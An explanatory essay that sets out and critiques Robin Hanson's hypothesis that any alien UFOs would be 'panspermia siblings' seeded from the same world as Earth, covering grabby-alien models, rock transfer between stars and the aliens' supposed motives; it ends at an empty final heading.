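# Robin Hanson's "panspermia siblings" hypothesis for alien UFOs

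## What does the hypothesis say, and how does it fit with a universe where aliens are rare?

The panspermia siblings hypothesis describes where alien visitors would most plausibly come from if any UFOs (now officially called UAP) were alien craft. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put it together in 2021. Panspermia is the spread of life from one world to another, in this case inside rock that an impact has knocked off a planet. Hanson proposes that a single seeding brought life to both Earth and the visitors' home world, which would make the visitors very distant relatives of everything alive here.

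Hanson gives his fullest account in *UFOs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The story begins on an older planet, which he calls Eden, where simple life arose through a very rare event and then evolved for billions of years. An impact threw a rock carrying living cells into space, and it drifted for millions of years until it reached the Sun's birth cluster, several thousand stars forming together from one cloud of gas. The young stars were close together, with a lot of debris flying between them, so life spread quickly to them all. The stars then drifted apart. Life evolved separately around these sibling stars for billions of years, and on one of their planets a civilization appeared millions of years before ours. Its people (or their machines) searched for the sibling stars, found Earth, and stayed to see what would evolve. Because the galaxy looks untouched, Hanson adds that they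 must have a rule against making large, visible changes to it.

Hanson writes that he is "not claiming this as fact", only that the story "isn't crazy". Econlib's *Alien bet*, a friend's account of a wager the two made around the end of May 2021, describes him as doubting that aliens are visiting now. He tells the story because, as he argues in *Panspermia Siblings*, also on Overcoming Bias, the idea that UFOs are alien is only as believable as the most believable story of how it could be true. One good story is therefore enough for his purpose, and a better rival story would not weaken the larger claim that UFOs are alien.

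Hanson developed the parts of this hypothesis at different times. The undated *Pondering Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias, is probably the oldest of the posts. After reading through seven years of three journals on astrobiology and the origin of life, Hanson listed six distances that life might have travelled to reach Earth, including from within the Sun's birth cluster. They range from a short hop into orbit and back to a direct flight between stars, and he thought every version except the last was feasible and likely. In November 2010, in *Beware future filters*, he remarked in passing that panspermia enlarges the "great filter", his name for all the obstacles between dead matter and a civilization that expands through space. He returned to the subject ten years later. Hanson (2020), in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*, dated 3 December, reviewed the standard theory of how life got from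 dead matter to us, and *Searching For Eden*, on Overcoming Bias, followed within two weeks. In that post he names Eden and suggests the Sun's siblings as good places to look for its other descendants. He mentions UFOs once, in a parenthesis, as another matter worth investigating.

Hanson did not connect panspermia with UFOs until 2021. *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low* records a poll of his Twitter followers on 5 May about the hardest UFO cases, which grouped aliens with foreign powers and secret societies in one answer. In a June post on Overcoming Bias, published by the 10th, he named panspermia siblings as the most likely way for such aliens to be here. *UFOs* came out around the start of July. Hanson therefore had reasons to believe in Eden before he used it to explain UFOs, which counts somewhat in his favour because he did not invent the seeding for that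 purpose. The later *Four Cases for Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias, reverses the argument and lists UFO reports among the reasons to believe in panspermia.

### Hard steps and grabby aliens

During the same months Hanson was working on a model in which aliens are extremely rare, and the visitors have to be squared with it. The model rests on a piece of statistics that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose that life has to pass through a series of steps in order, and that each has a constant chance per year of happening once the one before it is done. A step is "hard" if its average waiting time, *a*, is far longer than *T*, the time for which the planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through one hard step in time is then about *T*/*a*. For *n* of them in a row, all the waiting times must fit inside *T* together, and the chance is about

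*T*ⁿ / (*n*! · *a*₁ · *a*₂ · … · *a*ₙ).

Nobody knows the waiting times, but they do not change with *T*. The chance of success therefore grows as *T*ⁿ, so with six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. Almost no cell ever acquires them all, but a body has about thirty trillion cells, so about 40 percent of people develop cancer.

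Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate *n*, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. On a planet that completed every hard step within its window of length *T*, each step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however hard it was. The time left over at the end averages the same. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests about four hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that passed before the first life suggest twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle on six but consider anything from three to twelve plausible, a wide range because the estimate rests on a single planet.

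A power as high as six makes it puzzling that humanity appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support life, the *T*ⁿ rule makes them far more likely to produce civilizations, and almost all civilizations should appear long after today. With *n* at 6 and planets that can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the first one percent to appear. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, we would still be in roughly the first tenth.

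Hanson and colleagues answer that there is a deadline. Some civilizations are "grabby": they expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold, and stop others from arising there. Once these have filled the universe, nobody new can look out on an empty sky, so anyone who does look out on one must be early. The model has three parameters:

- the power *n*, which comes from the hard steps;
- a constant for how often grabby civilizations arise, which comes from treating humanity's date as a typical date for one to begin;
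- the speed at which they expand, which comes from the empty sky.

If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we would see them as huge patches in the sky, larger than the full moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their own light, which leaves little time to see them before they take over. The empty sky therefore suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light. From all this Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each will end up with between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. That is roughly one grabby civilization per million galaxies. (Most galaxies are small. The Milky Way counts as about a thousand average ones.) In *UFOs* Hanson applies the same figure to the origin of life on Eden. That claim is less well supported,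 because the model counts grabby civilizations and simple life could be far more common.

### Why visitors would be a surprise

Any aliens now in Earth's skies are not grabby, or they would have remade our region of space. They would have to be quiet, the term for every advanced civilization that is not grabby, including those that die young and those that stay at home. The model does not fix *R*, the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one. Hanson and colleagues calculate that at *n* = 6, *R* must exceed about ten thousand before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. *R* must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active now, if each lasts a million years.

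For comparison, a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors about humanity's own prospects gave a median *R* of about 2.5. At that value, fewer than one in four thousand galaxies like ours would have had another civilization by now. The ten-million figure is too high for Hanson's visitors, who are supposed to have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. The required *R* is inversely proportional to lifetime, so a lifetime of a hundred million years lowers it to about a hundred thousand. It cannot fall below ten thousand, the value needed for another civilization to have existed in our galaxy at all.

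To see how aliens could be here when the universe looks dead, Hanson considers four explanations for the empty sky. Aliens may be so rare that the nearest are too far away to see or to have reached us. They may be common but unable to travel between stars or make large visible changes. They may be common and travel everywhere, but enforce a rule against visible changes. Or they may arise rarely but in small clumps, in which case the first to appear in a clump can control the rest.

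Under the first two explanations, Earth has no visitors. The third would bring visitors, but Hanson finds it too much of a conspiracy theory. It would require civilizations with nothing in common to all follow the same rule. In a review of the paper, Moore (2022) argues that a single civilization with the urge to expand would be enough to defeat an explanation of this sort. The fourth also needs a rule, and Hanson admits that it too is "something of a conspiracy theory," but only one civilization has to maintain the rule, over a limited family of planets.

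The list may not be complete. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a civilization whose space industry is run autonomously by AI would spread by small probes and leave few traces, even without a rule requiring it. At one percent of light speed, such probes could cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years. Ivliev takes the absence of probes near the Sun as a sign that no such civilization arose within reach. A reader who thinks some UFOs are probes could accept most of this argument but conclude that such a civilization did arise, without assuming that it is a panspermia sibling of ours.

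### What clumps change

The model's figures for *R* assume that the chance of a grabby civilization arising in one region of space is independent of what happens in any other. Our own existence is then no evidence of other civilizations nearby, so if civilizations are rare in general, they are just as rare near us.

Panspermia breaks that independence. Let *q* be the chance that a birth cluster receives life, *N* the number of suitable planets in it, and *p* the chance that a seeded planet has produced a civilization by now. The average cluster has *qNp* civilizations, which is a tiny number if *q* is tiny. But if Earth got its life this way, the Sun's cluster did receive life, and the expected number of other civilizations in it is (*N* − 1)*p*, which does not depend on how rare Eden is. Vinding makes the same point in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* by noting that even if life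 is rare in the universe, it is no surprise, given that we exist, that we have animal cousins.

In *Panspermia Siblings*, Hanson imagines a cluster of ten thousand stars and only three hard steps between Earth's first life and us, each with odds of about one in ten. The chance *p* of passing all three is then about one in a thousand, so if every star had a suitable planet, the cluster would have about ten civilizations. If *p* were one in a billion, we would be alone in the cluster. The hypothesis therefore requires most of the great filter to have been at Eden, or in the passage from Eden, with the later steps fairly easy.

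In the June 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the model is quite consistent with "thousands or millions" of quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If this ratio, *R*, is a few thousand, we should still expect less than one other civilization in the galaxy's history. If it is a million, we should expect about a hundred, and siblings would not be needed to explain a visitor. But a high *R* also implies a dismal outlook for humanity, since *R* is the odds against a civilization like ours ever becoming grabby. The siblings hypothesis lets Hanson explain visitors while keeping *R* modest.

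Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which would support both a large *R* and clumps of life. This rule for reasoning about one's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours a large *R* in direct proportion to *R*. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the rule to clumps. If life spreads between stars in one galaxy but not in another, and the first has ten billion times as many living planets, then the odds are ten billion to one that you live in the first. The rule is contested, and the usual complaint is that it is presumptuous, as the essay's title acknowledges. The essay also points out that if our galaxy is full of life, as the argument implies it should be, it is harder to explain why we see no sign of it.

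The September 2021 text of the grabby aliens paper does not propose sibling visitors. In it, Hanson and colleagues mention panspermia only to allow for hard steps before Earth, and they make the usual assumption that it did not occur when they calculate which planets are habitable. They also reject the "zoo hypothesis", the idea that aliens watch us and hide, but only by assumption. They define a grabby civilization as one that changes how its space looks, so anyone inside would notice. This is not evidence against a zoo kept by quiet aliens, and the sibling story more or less describes a small zoo.

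### Siblings, or strangers from other galaxies?

Hanson calls siblings the most likely source of visitors. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), the writer Magnus Vinding makes a case for a more distant source. Vinding calls the sibling idea "highly speculative" and works out the alternative in much more detail, though he does not explicitly rank the two.

Part of the case is the number of habitable planets. Research that Vinding cites puts about 300 million in the Milky Way. At that rate, the roughly 67,500 large galaxies within 300 million light years would contain about twenty trillion, so even a very improbable evolutionary history could have happened more than once. The rest of the case is that aliens could have reached Earth even though the sky looks empty. Suppose that one advanced civilization arises in each sphere with a radius of 300 million light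 years. A civilization that started about 600 million years ago could have reached Earth by now, even from the sphere next to ours. The sky could still look empty because the light we see from more distant galaxies left them before any civilization had changed them. This could be true even if a third or more of civilizations were making visible changes.

The grabby aliens model supports this route more than its discouraging figures for our own galaxy suggest. If grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50 percent of space, then an average of 0.5 to 0.7 potential grabby civilizations were born close enough, and early enough, to have reached any given point. (If the average is *x*, the share of points that none has reached is *e*⁻ˣ.) Quiet civilizations are *R* times as common, so even at *R* = 2.5 there should be about one whose travellers could have reached Earth, if they move as fast as grabby ones.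 Hanson makes a similar point in the June post, where he says that in the model aliens appear often enough that some may have come here by now.

The proviso is a large one, because many quiet civilizations are quiet only in the sense that they are dead or never left home. Those that do cross between galaxies must find Earth among trillions of planets, which in practice means spreading nearly everywhere without any branch ever building anything visible. This is nearly the same as the third explanation, which Hanson rejected as a conspiracy. Siblings have only a few stars to visit and a reason to visit them, although a commenter on *Panspermia Siblings* objected that those stars must by now be scattered across the whole Milky Way, and that it would be odd to cross the galaxy to visit one and settle nowhere else. The choice between Hanson and Vinding depends on whether it is harder to believe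 that a rock happened to carry life between stars or that civilizations held back across many galaxies. Anyone who thinks such a transfer is close to impossible will find Vinding's explanation more plausible.

### Can our date still count?

The other difficulty comes from Hanson's own model, which uses humanity's date in cosmic history to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise. In his February 2021 talk, *A simple model of grabby aliens*, Hanson gave the condition for using that date: "If we might become grabby, our date is a sample". But the siblings are here to stop us from becoming grabby. If they are sure to succeed, the condition fails, and it seems we should discard both the date and the estimate that made aliens rare.

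The September paper responds to a related worry, that our descendants may choose not to expand, by arguing that a counterfactual number can be as good a data point as a real one. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a person on a strange planet who can tell from the way things move that they could jump 1.3 metres, compared with half a metre on Earth. That person can work out, without jumping, that the planet's gravity is like that of Mars.

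I think the reply carries over to the siblings, with a correction.

The date at which humans would have begun to expand, if left alone, depends on the hard steps, which aliens watching us don't change. But under the hypothesis, at least one sibling in our clump arose before us, so the calculation should use the date of the first sibling instead of ours. Hanson puts the typical gap between siblings at several hundred million years. Using a date 300 million years earlier, out of 13.8 billion, raises the estimated birth rate by about 14 percent at *n* = 6. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, which Hanson and colleagues claim to know only to within a factor of two.

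The hypothesis conflicts more with another of the paper's assumptions, that quiet civilizations have little effect on the cosmos and do not keep grabby ones from arising. In the hypothesis, keeping grabby civilizations from arising is largely what the siblings do. If this happens in only one clump, it makes no difference to a model of the whole universe, but it cannot happen in all of them. If the first civilization in every clump held back and made the others hold back too, nobody would be filling the universe, there would be no deadline, and Hanson would lose his explanation of why we are so early.

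## Could one planet have seeded the Sun's birth cluster with life?

Earth can have panspermia siblings only if a rock carrying life reached the Sun's birth cluster, and Hanson concedes that such transfers look very rare. He answers this objection with four arguments in *Four Cases for Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias. The post is undated but quotes an account of a paper from late 2022, so he wrote it more than a year after he proposed the siblings. Star formation peaked about four billion years after the Big Bang, some 5.5 billion years before Earth formed. A planet from that peak could have had life for billions of years before Earth existed.

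### The case for Eden

Hanson's first argument is that the earliest life we know of already looks complex. In *Searching For Eden*, also on Overcoming Bias, he estimates from the design of living things that life needed at least ten hard steps, more than the few visible in Earth's fossils. In the standard theory, the chance of completing the steps rises as a power of a planet's habitable volume, metabolism and time, so with this many steps, civilizations should appear on planets that are outstanding in all three. Hanson thinks Earth is not outstanding, which would make it an odd place to find us. If most of the hard steps happened on Eden, only Eden needed to be outstanding.

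He admits that early life may have been simpler than it looks, or that complexity may have grown faster at first. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that we may not have found the traces of simpler life. So little survives from that time that the missing fossils are weak evidence that simpler life never existed on Earth.

Another argument for seeding is that the Sun's birth cluster may have been large. A cluster with ten times as many stars is ten times as likely to catch a rock carrying life, so a star that received life this way probably came from a large cluster. Hanson quotes an account that takes traces of strong winds and supernovae in the early solar system as evidence of a birthplace like the Orion complex, which has enough gas for at least 100,000 stars like the Sun. This supports seeding only a little, because larger clusters have more stars, and so a random star tends to come from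 a larger-than-average cluster anyway. The Orion complex is also hundreds of light years across, far too wide to be a single cluster whose stars could swap rocks.

Hanson's fourth argument for the seeding is the UFO reports. He explains alien visitors as siblings, so any chance that the reports are of aliens raises the chance that the seeding happened. That inference is valid, but using the raised chance to argue that UFOs are alien would count the same reports twice. An estimate of whether UFOs are alien has to take the probability of the seeding from the other arguments and from the physics of rocks.

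### What the extra time is worth

Hanson's remaining argument is that starting on Eden gives life more time. He reasons that if life had already spent as long on Eden as on Earth, it would have passed about six hard steps there and six here, for a total of twelve. Under the power law, doubling the time for twelve steps multiplies the chance of success by 2¹² = 4,096, and he takes this as the factor favouring Eden over an origin on Earth.

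That factor is too high for the history he describes. It adds up every way of dividing twelve steps between the two periods, including all twelve on Eden and none here. If exactly six steps happened in each period of length *T*, the factor is

(*T*⁶/6!) · (*T*⁶/6!) ÷ (*T*¹²/12!) = 12!/(6! · 6!) = 924.

This correction, which Hanson does not make, reduces his gain by a factor of about four. The assumption of twelve steps matters more. If life needed only six steps, doubling the time would give a gain of 2⁶ = 64, or 20 if three steps happened in each period. The case for twelve rests largely on the apparent complexity of early life, so the argument from time is not independent of the first argument.

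Either gain must then be multiplied by the chance of a successful transfer. Since Eden could have seeded any suitable planet, the relevant figure is *s*, the average number of other suitable planets that one living planet seeds. Hanson also includes a factor *K*, the number of planets fit for hardy single cells for every planet fit for complex life. Eden is then the better explanation if 924 · *K* · *s* is greater than one. If *K* is 1, *s* must be above about 0.001. *K* may well be larger, since single cells could live near the galactic centre or beside a flaring red dwarf, where Hanson thinks fragile life like ours would not last.

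### Launch, flight and landing

A rock can leave a planet like Earth at about 11 km/s, and giant planets can throw it out of the system later. The planetary scientist Jay Melosh found in 2003 that Jupiter and Saturn eject up to a third of the meteorites from our rocky planets, according to *Minimal Energy Transfer of Solid Material Between Planetary Systems* (2008). This answers a reader of Overcoming Bias who objected that a rock has to leave at more than 40 km/s to escape both its planet and its star, and that such a blow would melt it.

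Melosh had also explained how an impact can eject a rock from a planet without melting it. Near the surface, the shock reflects and throws off fragments that are never exposed to its full pressure. *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth* (Turyshev 2026) reviews the evidence that cells could survive this. Many cells of the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survive a shock of 1.4 gigapascals, and some survive nearly 3. Martian meteorites prove that rocks travel between planets, and the inside of one of them has stayed below about 40 °C since before it left Mars.

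The time in space is a greater danger. Adams and Spergel note in *Lithopanspermia in Star Forming Clusters* that rocks from Mars typically take 30 to 50 million years just to leave a system like ours, and at least about four million. Cosmic rays damage the cells all that time. Turyshev estimates that cells need half a metre to a metre of rock above them for a flight of 100,000 to ten million years, and far more for one of 100 million years. In a rock less than 60 centimetres across, cosmic rays can set off showers of particles that increase the dose at the centre. A boulder shields cells well only if it is at least about 2.6 metres across.

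Most estimates of seeding count much smaller rocks. Adams and Spergel set the minimum at ten kilograms, a rock about 20 centimetres across. Under their size distribution, only about one in 200 of these rocks is at least 2.6 metres across, so their count of useful rocks may be 200 times too high for long flights.

Another star's planets must then capture the rock, which depends mostly on how fast the rock is moving. Adams and Napier (2022), in *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems*, find that for fast rocks the target area for capture shrinks as the sixth power of speed. The Solar System mainly captures interstellar objects moving slower than about 4 km/s. Half of those it captures are lost within about 840,000 years, and only about one in 10,000 hits Earth.

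Entry into the atmosphere heats only the outer two to five centimetres of a rock, so it spares cells deep inside. The impact is harder to assess. Turyshev considers it another severe filter, though landing in deep water or soft sediment would reduce the shock.

### From Eden to the cluster

Eden did not move with the young stars, so its rocks would have arrived fast. Hanson assumes a speed of 30 km/s, which would carry a rock 100 light years in a million years. If dormant cells survive no longer than a million years, Eden was within about 100 light years of the cluster. Hanson also suggests that Eden may have been towards the galactic centre, where stars are closer together, but this conflicts with the 100-light-year limit unless cells survive far longer or rocks travel much faster.

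Few cells may survive even a million years. *The Habitability of the Galactic Bulge* models the number of survivors as declining exponentially, with a typical survival time of perhaps 100,000 years or more. If that time is 100,000 years, about one cell in 22,000 would be alive after a million. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Likelihood of Panspermia* (2021) describes a simulation by Raphael Gobat and colleagues in which panspermia is most likely in the dense centre of a galaxy, but is much less effective everywhere than life starting locally. The comparison with local origins matters less to Hanson, because he thinks life starts locally on almost no planets.

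Estimates of *s* differ enormously. Adams and Spergel calculate that if Earth launched ten rocks carrying life each year for four billion years, and every landing succeeded, it should have seeded about 0.9 planets around other stars. That is hundreds of times the break-even value. But these rocks have, on average, two billion years to reach another star. If cells survive for ten million years, the estimate falls to about 0.005. If they survive for one million years, as Hanson assumes, it falls to about 0.0005, roughly half the break-even value. The calculation also assumes that most of the receiving stars are binaries, which capture rocks more easily. Adams and Napier later calculated an average capture rate for the Solar System that is several thousand times lower.

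Turyshev quotes Adams and Napier's estimate that, outside the birth cluster, Earth would receive about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seedings from other stars, before allowing for cells that land but fail to take hold. They assume that those stars have planets with life. If every system sent out rocks carrying life, each would on average receive as many as it sent, so 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also a rough estimate of *s*, two million times smaller than Hanson's hypothesis requires.

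Part of the gap comes from the way Adams and Napier count living rocks. In one case they start from Melosh's estimate that a planet like Earth launches about 15 a year, or some 70 billion over the age of the Solar System. They convert this to a share of the *mass* of ejected rock and apply that share to the *number* of rocks. Since most of the mass is in a few huge bodies, this leaves only about a thousand living rocks per system, or a million if they start from the mass of Earth's biosphere. Using Melosh's count directly would raise their estimate at least 70,000-fold, which could bring it to Hanson's 0.001, but only for cells that survive billions of years in space.

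Siraj and Loeb (2020), in *Possible Transfer of Life by Earth-Grazing Objects to Exoplanetary Systems*, propose that life could leave a planet without an impact, on objects that pick up microbes as they skim the top of the atmosphere. Siraj and Loeb estimate that binary stars have captured between ten and a thousand such objects carrying living colonies since the Solar System formed. If one in 10,000 of these reached a habitable planet, *s* would be between 0.001 and 0.1. That would be enough for Hanson's hypothesis, but the estimate assumes that every object picks up a colony of extremely hardy microbes. Kakharov and Loeb (2026), in *Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS*, examine whether microbes could also cross between stars inside icy comets.

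Hanson's own *Pondering Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a route with a shorter journey. About every 50 million years, a star in the galaxy's main ring passes close to a giant gas cloud, and comet impacts on its planets could throw up dust carrying life that reaches the cloud in 100,000 years. But the cloud might not form stars for another 10 to 100 million years, and dust offers life almost no protection. Turyshev cites an estimate, based on an International Space Station experiment, that bacteria in dried pellets a millimetre thick would survive two to eight years in space.

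In *Searching For Eden* Hanson guessed that the gas and debris around young stars would help them catch passing rocks, and Adams and Napier's results support him. For its first three to five million years, a young star has a disk of gas that can stop a ten-kilogram rock arriving at 1 km/s almost anywhere within 150 astronomical units (AU) of the star, where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 40 km/s, their formula still gives a capture radius of nearly 8 AU. In Hanson's hypothesis, this is the most plausible way for life to enter the cluster from outside. But the rock would stop among planets that were still forming, and nobody knows how many cells would survive the collisions that built them.

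### From star to star

Once one system in the cluster had life, spreading it to the others would have been much easier. Adams and Napier estimate that stars in a cluster are about a thousand times as densely packed as those near the Sun today, and move relative to one another at about a fortieth of the speed. *Chaotic exchange of solid material between planetary systems* (2012), by Belbruno and colleagues, describes rocks that barely escape one star and drift along chaotic paths until another barely captures them. The review *Interstellar planetesimals* (2022) gives their estimate of the chance of transfer as 0.15 percent. Adams and Spergel get almost the same figure, 0.16 percent, for slow rocks in a cluster of 300 stars. Because some 10¹⁶ rocks leave each young system, they conclude that nearly every star in a cluster shares rocks with all the others.

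Far fewer rocks carry life. Adams and Spergel model a cluster of 300 systems in which one has life and launches about ten million life-bearing rocks over ten million years. If the rocks leave slowly, other systems capture 16,000, and one or two of those land on rocky planets. If they leave at 5 km/s, typical of rocks thrown out by a planet like Jupiter, other systems capture ten, and the expected number of landings is 0.001. The slow case is the exception, since Adams and Napier estimate that only about 7.5 percent of rocks leave slowly enough to stay in the cluster.

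Hanson's example of ten civilizations among ten thousand stars requires life to reach every star. Adams and Spergel's slow case, scaled up to a cluster of that size, gives about 33 newly living planets in ten million years. At Hanson's odds of one in a thousand, that means about 0.03 civilizations. In their optimistic case, a rock the size of a baseball is enough to protect cells, one captured rock in a thousand hits a planet, and every landing succeeds. Life would then reach about half of the ten thousand stars, giving about five civilizations. But Turyshev's figures for shielding suggest that a rock that small is unlikely to protect cells if it first spends millions of years in its home system.

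A long-lived cluster would help life spread, because each planet that gains life launches rocks of its own. Nobody has measured the Sun's cluster directly. Adams and Napier put its lifetime at 10 to 100 million years, while Adams and Spergel say that most clusters disperse within 20 million years and about one in ten lasts 100 to 500 million. By their equations, slow rocks would need about 150 million years to carry life through most of a cluster of ten thousand stars, so Hanson's hypothesis requires the Sun's cluster to have been unusually long-lived as well as large.

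Eden removes one objection to life spreading inside the cluster, which is that life may not have had time to arise there before the cluster dispersed. Turyshev reports that Adams and Napier expect 3 × 10⁻⁵ seedings of Earth by its siblings, but only about 10⁻⁹ if life could not arise on any of them in that time. Life from Eden would have already evolved when it arrived.

Eden may have seeded only Earth. Earth had about 400 million years to receive its first life, and the cluster was probably gone for most of that time. An Eden would imply siblings only if the disks caught the rock or life spread easily from one star to the next.

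### Looking for relatives

Astronomers search for the Sun's siblings among stars that match its age and chemical make-up and whose orbits may trace back to the same place. Hanson's hypothesis involves thousands of siblings, but astronomers have proposed only a few candidates, including HD 162826 and HD 186302, and none is certain.

Oxygen in the air of a sibling's planet would be a sign of life but not of common descent. If a survey of many planets found life much more often around solar siblings than around similar stars born elsewhere, shared seeding would be the natural explanation. Turyshev expects no such pattern, because transfer between stars is so inefficient that if life is common, it must have started many times. A sample would be better evidence. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested looking for the same genetic code and molecular handedness as life on Earth, although these would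 prove little if chemistry allows no alternatives.

Related life on Mars would not be evidence for Eden, since rocks have certainly travelled from Mars to Earth. Turyshev considers early Mars the only serious outside source of Earth's life. O'Callaghan (2026), in *Scientists are now seriously asking if humans were seeded by aliens*, reports that Mars may have become habitable before Earth because it is smaller and cooled faster. But Mars is no older than the rest of the Solar System, so starting there would not have given life the extra billions of years that produce Hanson's factor of 924.

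Hanson offers one test that needs no telescope. Any cells that crossed between stars had to lie dormant deep in rock for very long periods, so he predicts that the life now deep in Earth's crust is early and simple, and does not descend from surface life that moved down. Finding that it all descended from surface life would count against Eden, but not heavily, since the original rock-dwelling cells could have died out. Confirming the prediction would not be strong evidence for Eden either, because other origins could also explain it. Cells from Mars would also have come in rock, and Turyshev expects any such cells to be organisms that already lived in its pores and cracks. Even if life began on Earth, the heavy bombardment of the young planet may have sterilized its surface, as Adams and Spergel mention, leaving only the deepest cells alive.

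## Why would such aliens come here and show themselves only in glimpses?

Even if rocks carried life from Eden to several of the Sun's siblings, and one of those siblings produced a civilization before Earth did, that civilization's behaviour would be strange in two ways. It can cross interstellar space but has not remade the galaxy. And if UFOs are its craft, they neither stay hidden nor make contact, although it could easily do either. Hanson thinks this odd behaviour is the main reason people refuse to believe that UFOs are alien.

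Hanson sets out the problem in *UFO Stylized Social Facts*, dated 28 March 2021 in *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website. Life on two sibling planets would very likely have reached our present level millions of years apart. We have only just reached it, so the visitors must be far ahead of us. In that time, a civilization able to reach Earth could have gone everywhere else as well, so something must have held it back.

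### A ban on colonies

Hanson's answer is the rule against visible changes, which he thinks a strong central government probably enforces. *Explaining Stylized UFO Facts* (30 March 2021) describes how such a government might arise. Organizations on Earth have grown larger and more complex for centuries, and he expects the trend to lead to one government for a whole civilization. That is feasible within a single star system, where messages arrive quickly and weapons can reach almost anything, but much harder once other stars have self-sufficient colonies. A civilization therefore has to unite before it spreads, and its government then has good reason to forbid colonies, which could ignore its laws and threaten its leaders' status. Environmental or anti-colonial beliefs might make the ban popular.

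The aliens' ban on leaving their home system does not stop other civilizations from expanding. The most likely rivals are on the other planets seeded from Eden, so the aliens' government has a reason to find and watch those planets. In *Our Alien Stalkers* (6 May 2023), Hanson describes rare exceptions to the ban for expeditions to sibling stars where telescopes have shown signs of life.

The surest way to deal with a rival would be to destroy it early. Since we are alive, Hanson infers that the siblings are reluctant to kill or dominate us. They must value something about us that their interference would spoil, so they hope we will follow their ban on expansion by choice. He suggests that a moral ideology explains both this restraint and the ban. The restraint is still a demanding extra assumption, because it requires a government that keeps its own people at home for millions of years but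 has moral objections to sterilizing Earth, even though only microbes lived here for most of the planet's history.

### Status without conversation

Hanson's *UFOs* (Overcoming Bias, 24 June 2021) explains how the siblings might win us over. Social animals have status ladders, and those lower down tend to defer to and copy those above. Humans have tamed other species by taking the top place on their ladders, and the siblings would do the same to us. They would stay close for a long time, show off astonishing abilities and harm nobody, until we came to see them as very senior members of our tribe rather than hostile outsiders.

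Once we were sure the aliens existed, we could see that they travel between stars yet have left the galaxy untouched. We would conclude, without being told, that they have a rule against expansion and a government able to enforce it, and we might adopt both.

Talking would put this at risk. We would ask about their nature, history and plans, and Hanson expects that many of us would hate some of the answers, because people easily take offence at human cultures only slightly different from their own. If they refused to answer a question, we would guess that they were hiding something bad. Staying silent is safer, and showing themselves only briefly keeps us from working out their technology or finding their bases.

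A distant government would also want its agents to stay silent. If the home world were 30,000 light years away, an agent here who asked for instructions would wait at least 60,000 years for a reply, so the government would have to approve a plan in advance and would want a simple one. It would also worry that agents who talked with us might "go native" and join us in expanding.

### An earlier story about incompetence

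Hanson had not yet proposed this strategy when he wrote *Non-UFO Local Alien Clues* on 9 May 2020, seven months before he named Eden. He mentioned in passing that visitors might come from the Sun's own birth cluster, but he doubted that aliens would reveal themselves only in the sky. If they wanted to influence us, they could also edit our DNA, start pandemics or whisper hints to leaders, and we should sometimes catch them doing so. If we see them only because they are careless, we should also come across their mines and rubbish. He counted the lack of such traces as evidence against alien UFOs. The status strategy partly answers this, since aliens who want our free consent would not tamper with our DNA. It does not explain why nobody has found a base or rubbish.

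In March 2021, Hanson explained this behavior by incompetence. A government without competitors for millions of years would accumulate rules and lose its flexibility, a process he calls "rot". It would send agents to Earth under tight rules, with political officers to watch them and little ability to make their own equipment. The UFOs might be patches of glowing air that these agents produce with beams from hidden projectors in orbit, to provoke us and record how we react. The agents would dread making decisions and would send home cheerful reports, perhaps without understanding our languages.

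In that version the displays achieve almost nothing, but three months later Hanson presented them as a sensible plan for taming us. *Our Alien Stalkers* keeps the plan and adds the threat that the siblings will control us more directly or exterminate us if we do not go along with the rule.

In a later post, Hanson extends the argument to visitors from the deep ocean, the future or other dimensions. These visitors also come here without colonizing, so they too might have a rule against colonization and want us to follow it. The status strategy therefore does not depend on panspermia. If it explains the glimpses equally well for visitors from anywhere, the glimpses are not evidence that the visitors are siblings.

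### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, rejects any such story. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens*, a blog post from 9 August 2023, reprints much of his argument, which apparently first appeared as a tweet.

Hanson argues that known physics allows for robots a thousandth of a millimetre across, comparable to bacteria but held together by stronger chemical bonds. Visitors could do all the surveillance they wanted with these, so they would not need large flying vehicles. He is very uncertain about what else aliens could build, but he treats these robots as a lower limit on their abilities.

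He also expects any aliens who cross interstellar space to have become superintelligent long before. If such beings wanted to hide, "they'd stay hidden successfully". If they wanted to help us and did not mind being seen, nobody would be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither to help nor to hide, they would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy.

Yudkowsky also replies to Hanson that aliens who wanted to change our opinions, and had no rule against interfering with us, could rewrite our brains. Aliens who wanted to leave us alone would show no sign of their presence. Aliens who wanted status in our eyes could find much better ways to get it than disreputable UFO stories. He does not claim to know what aliens want, but he argues that few goals, and unlikely ones, would make it best to fly around in visible craft while otherwise staying hidden.

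### What Vinding can answer

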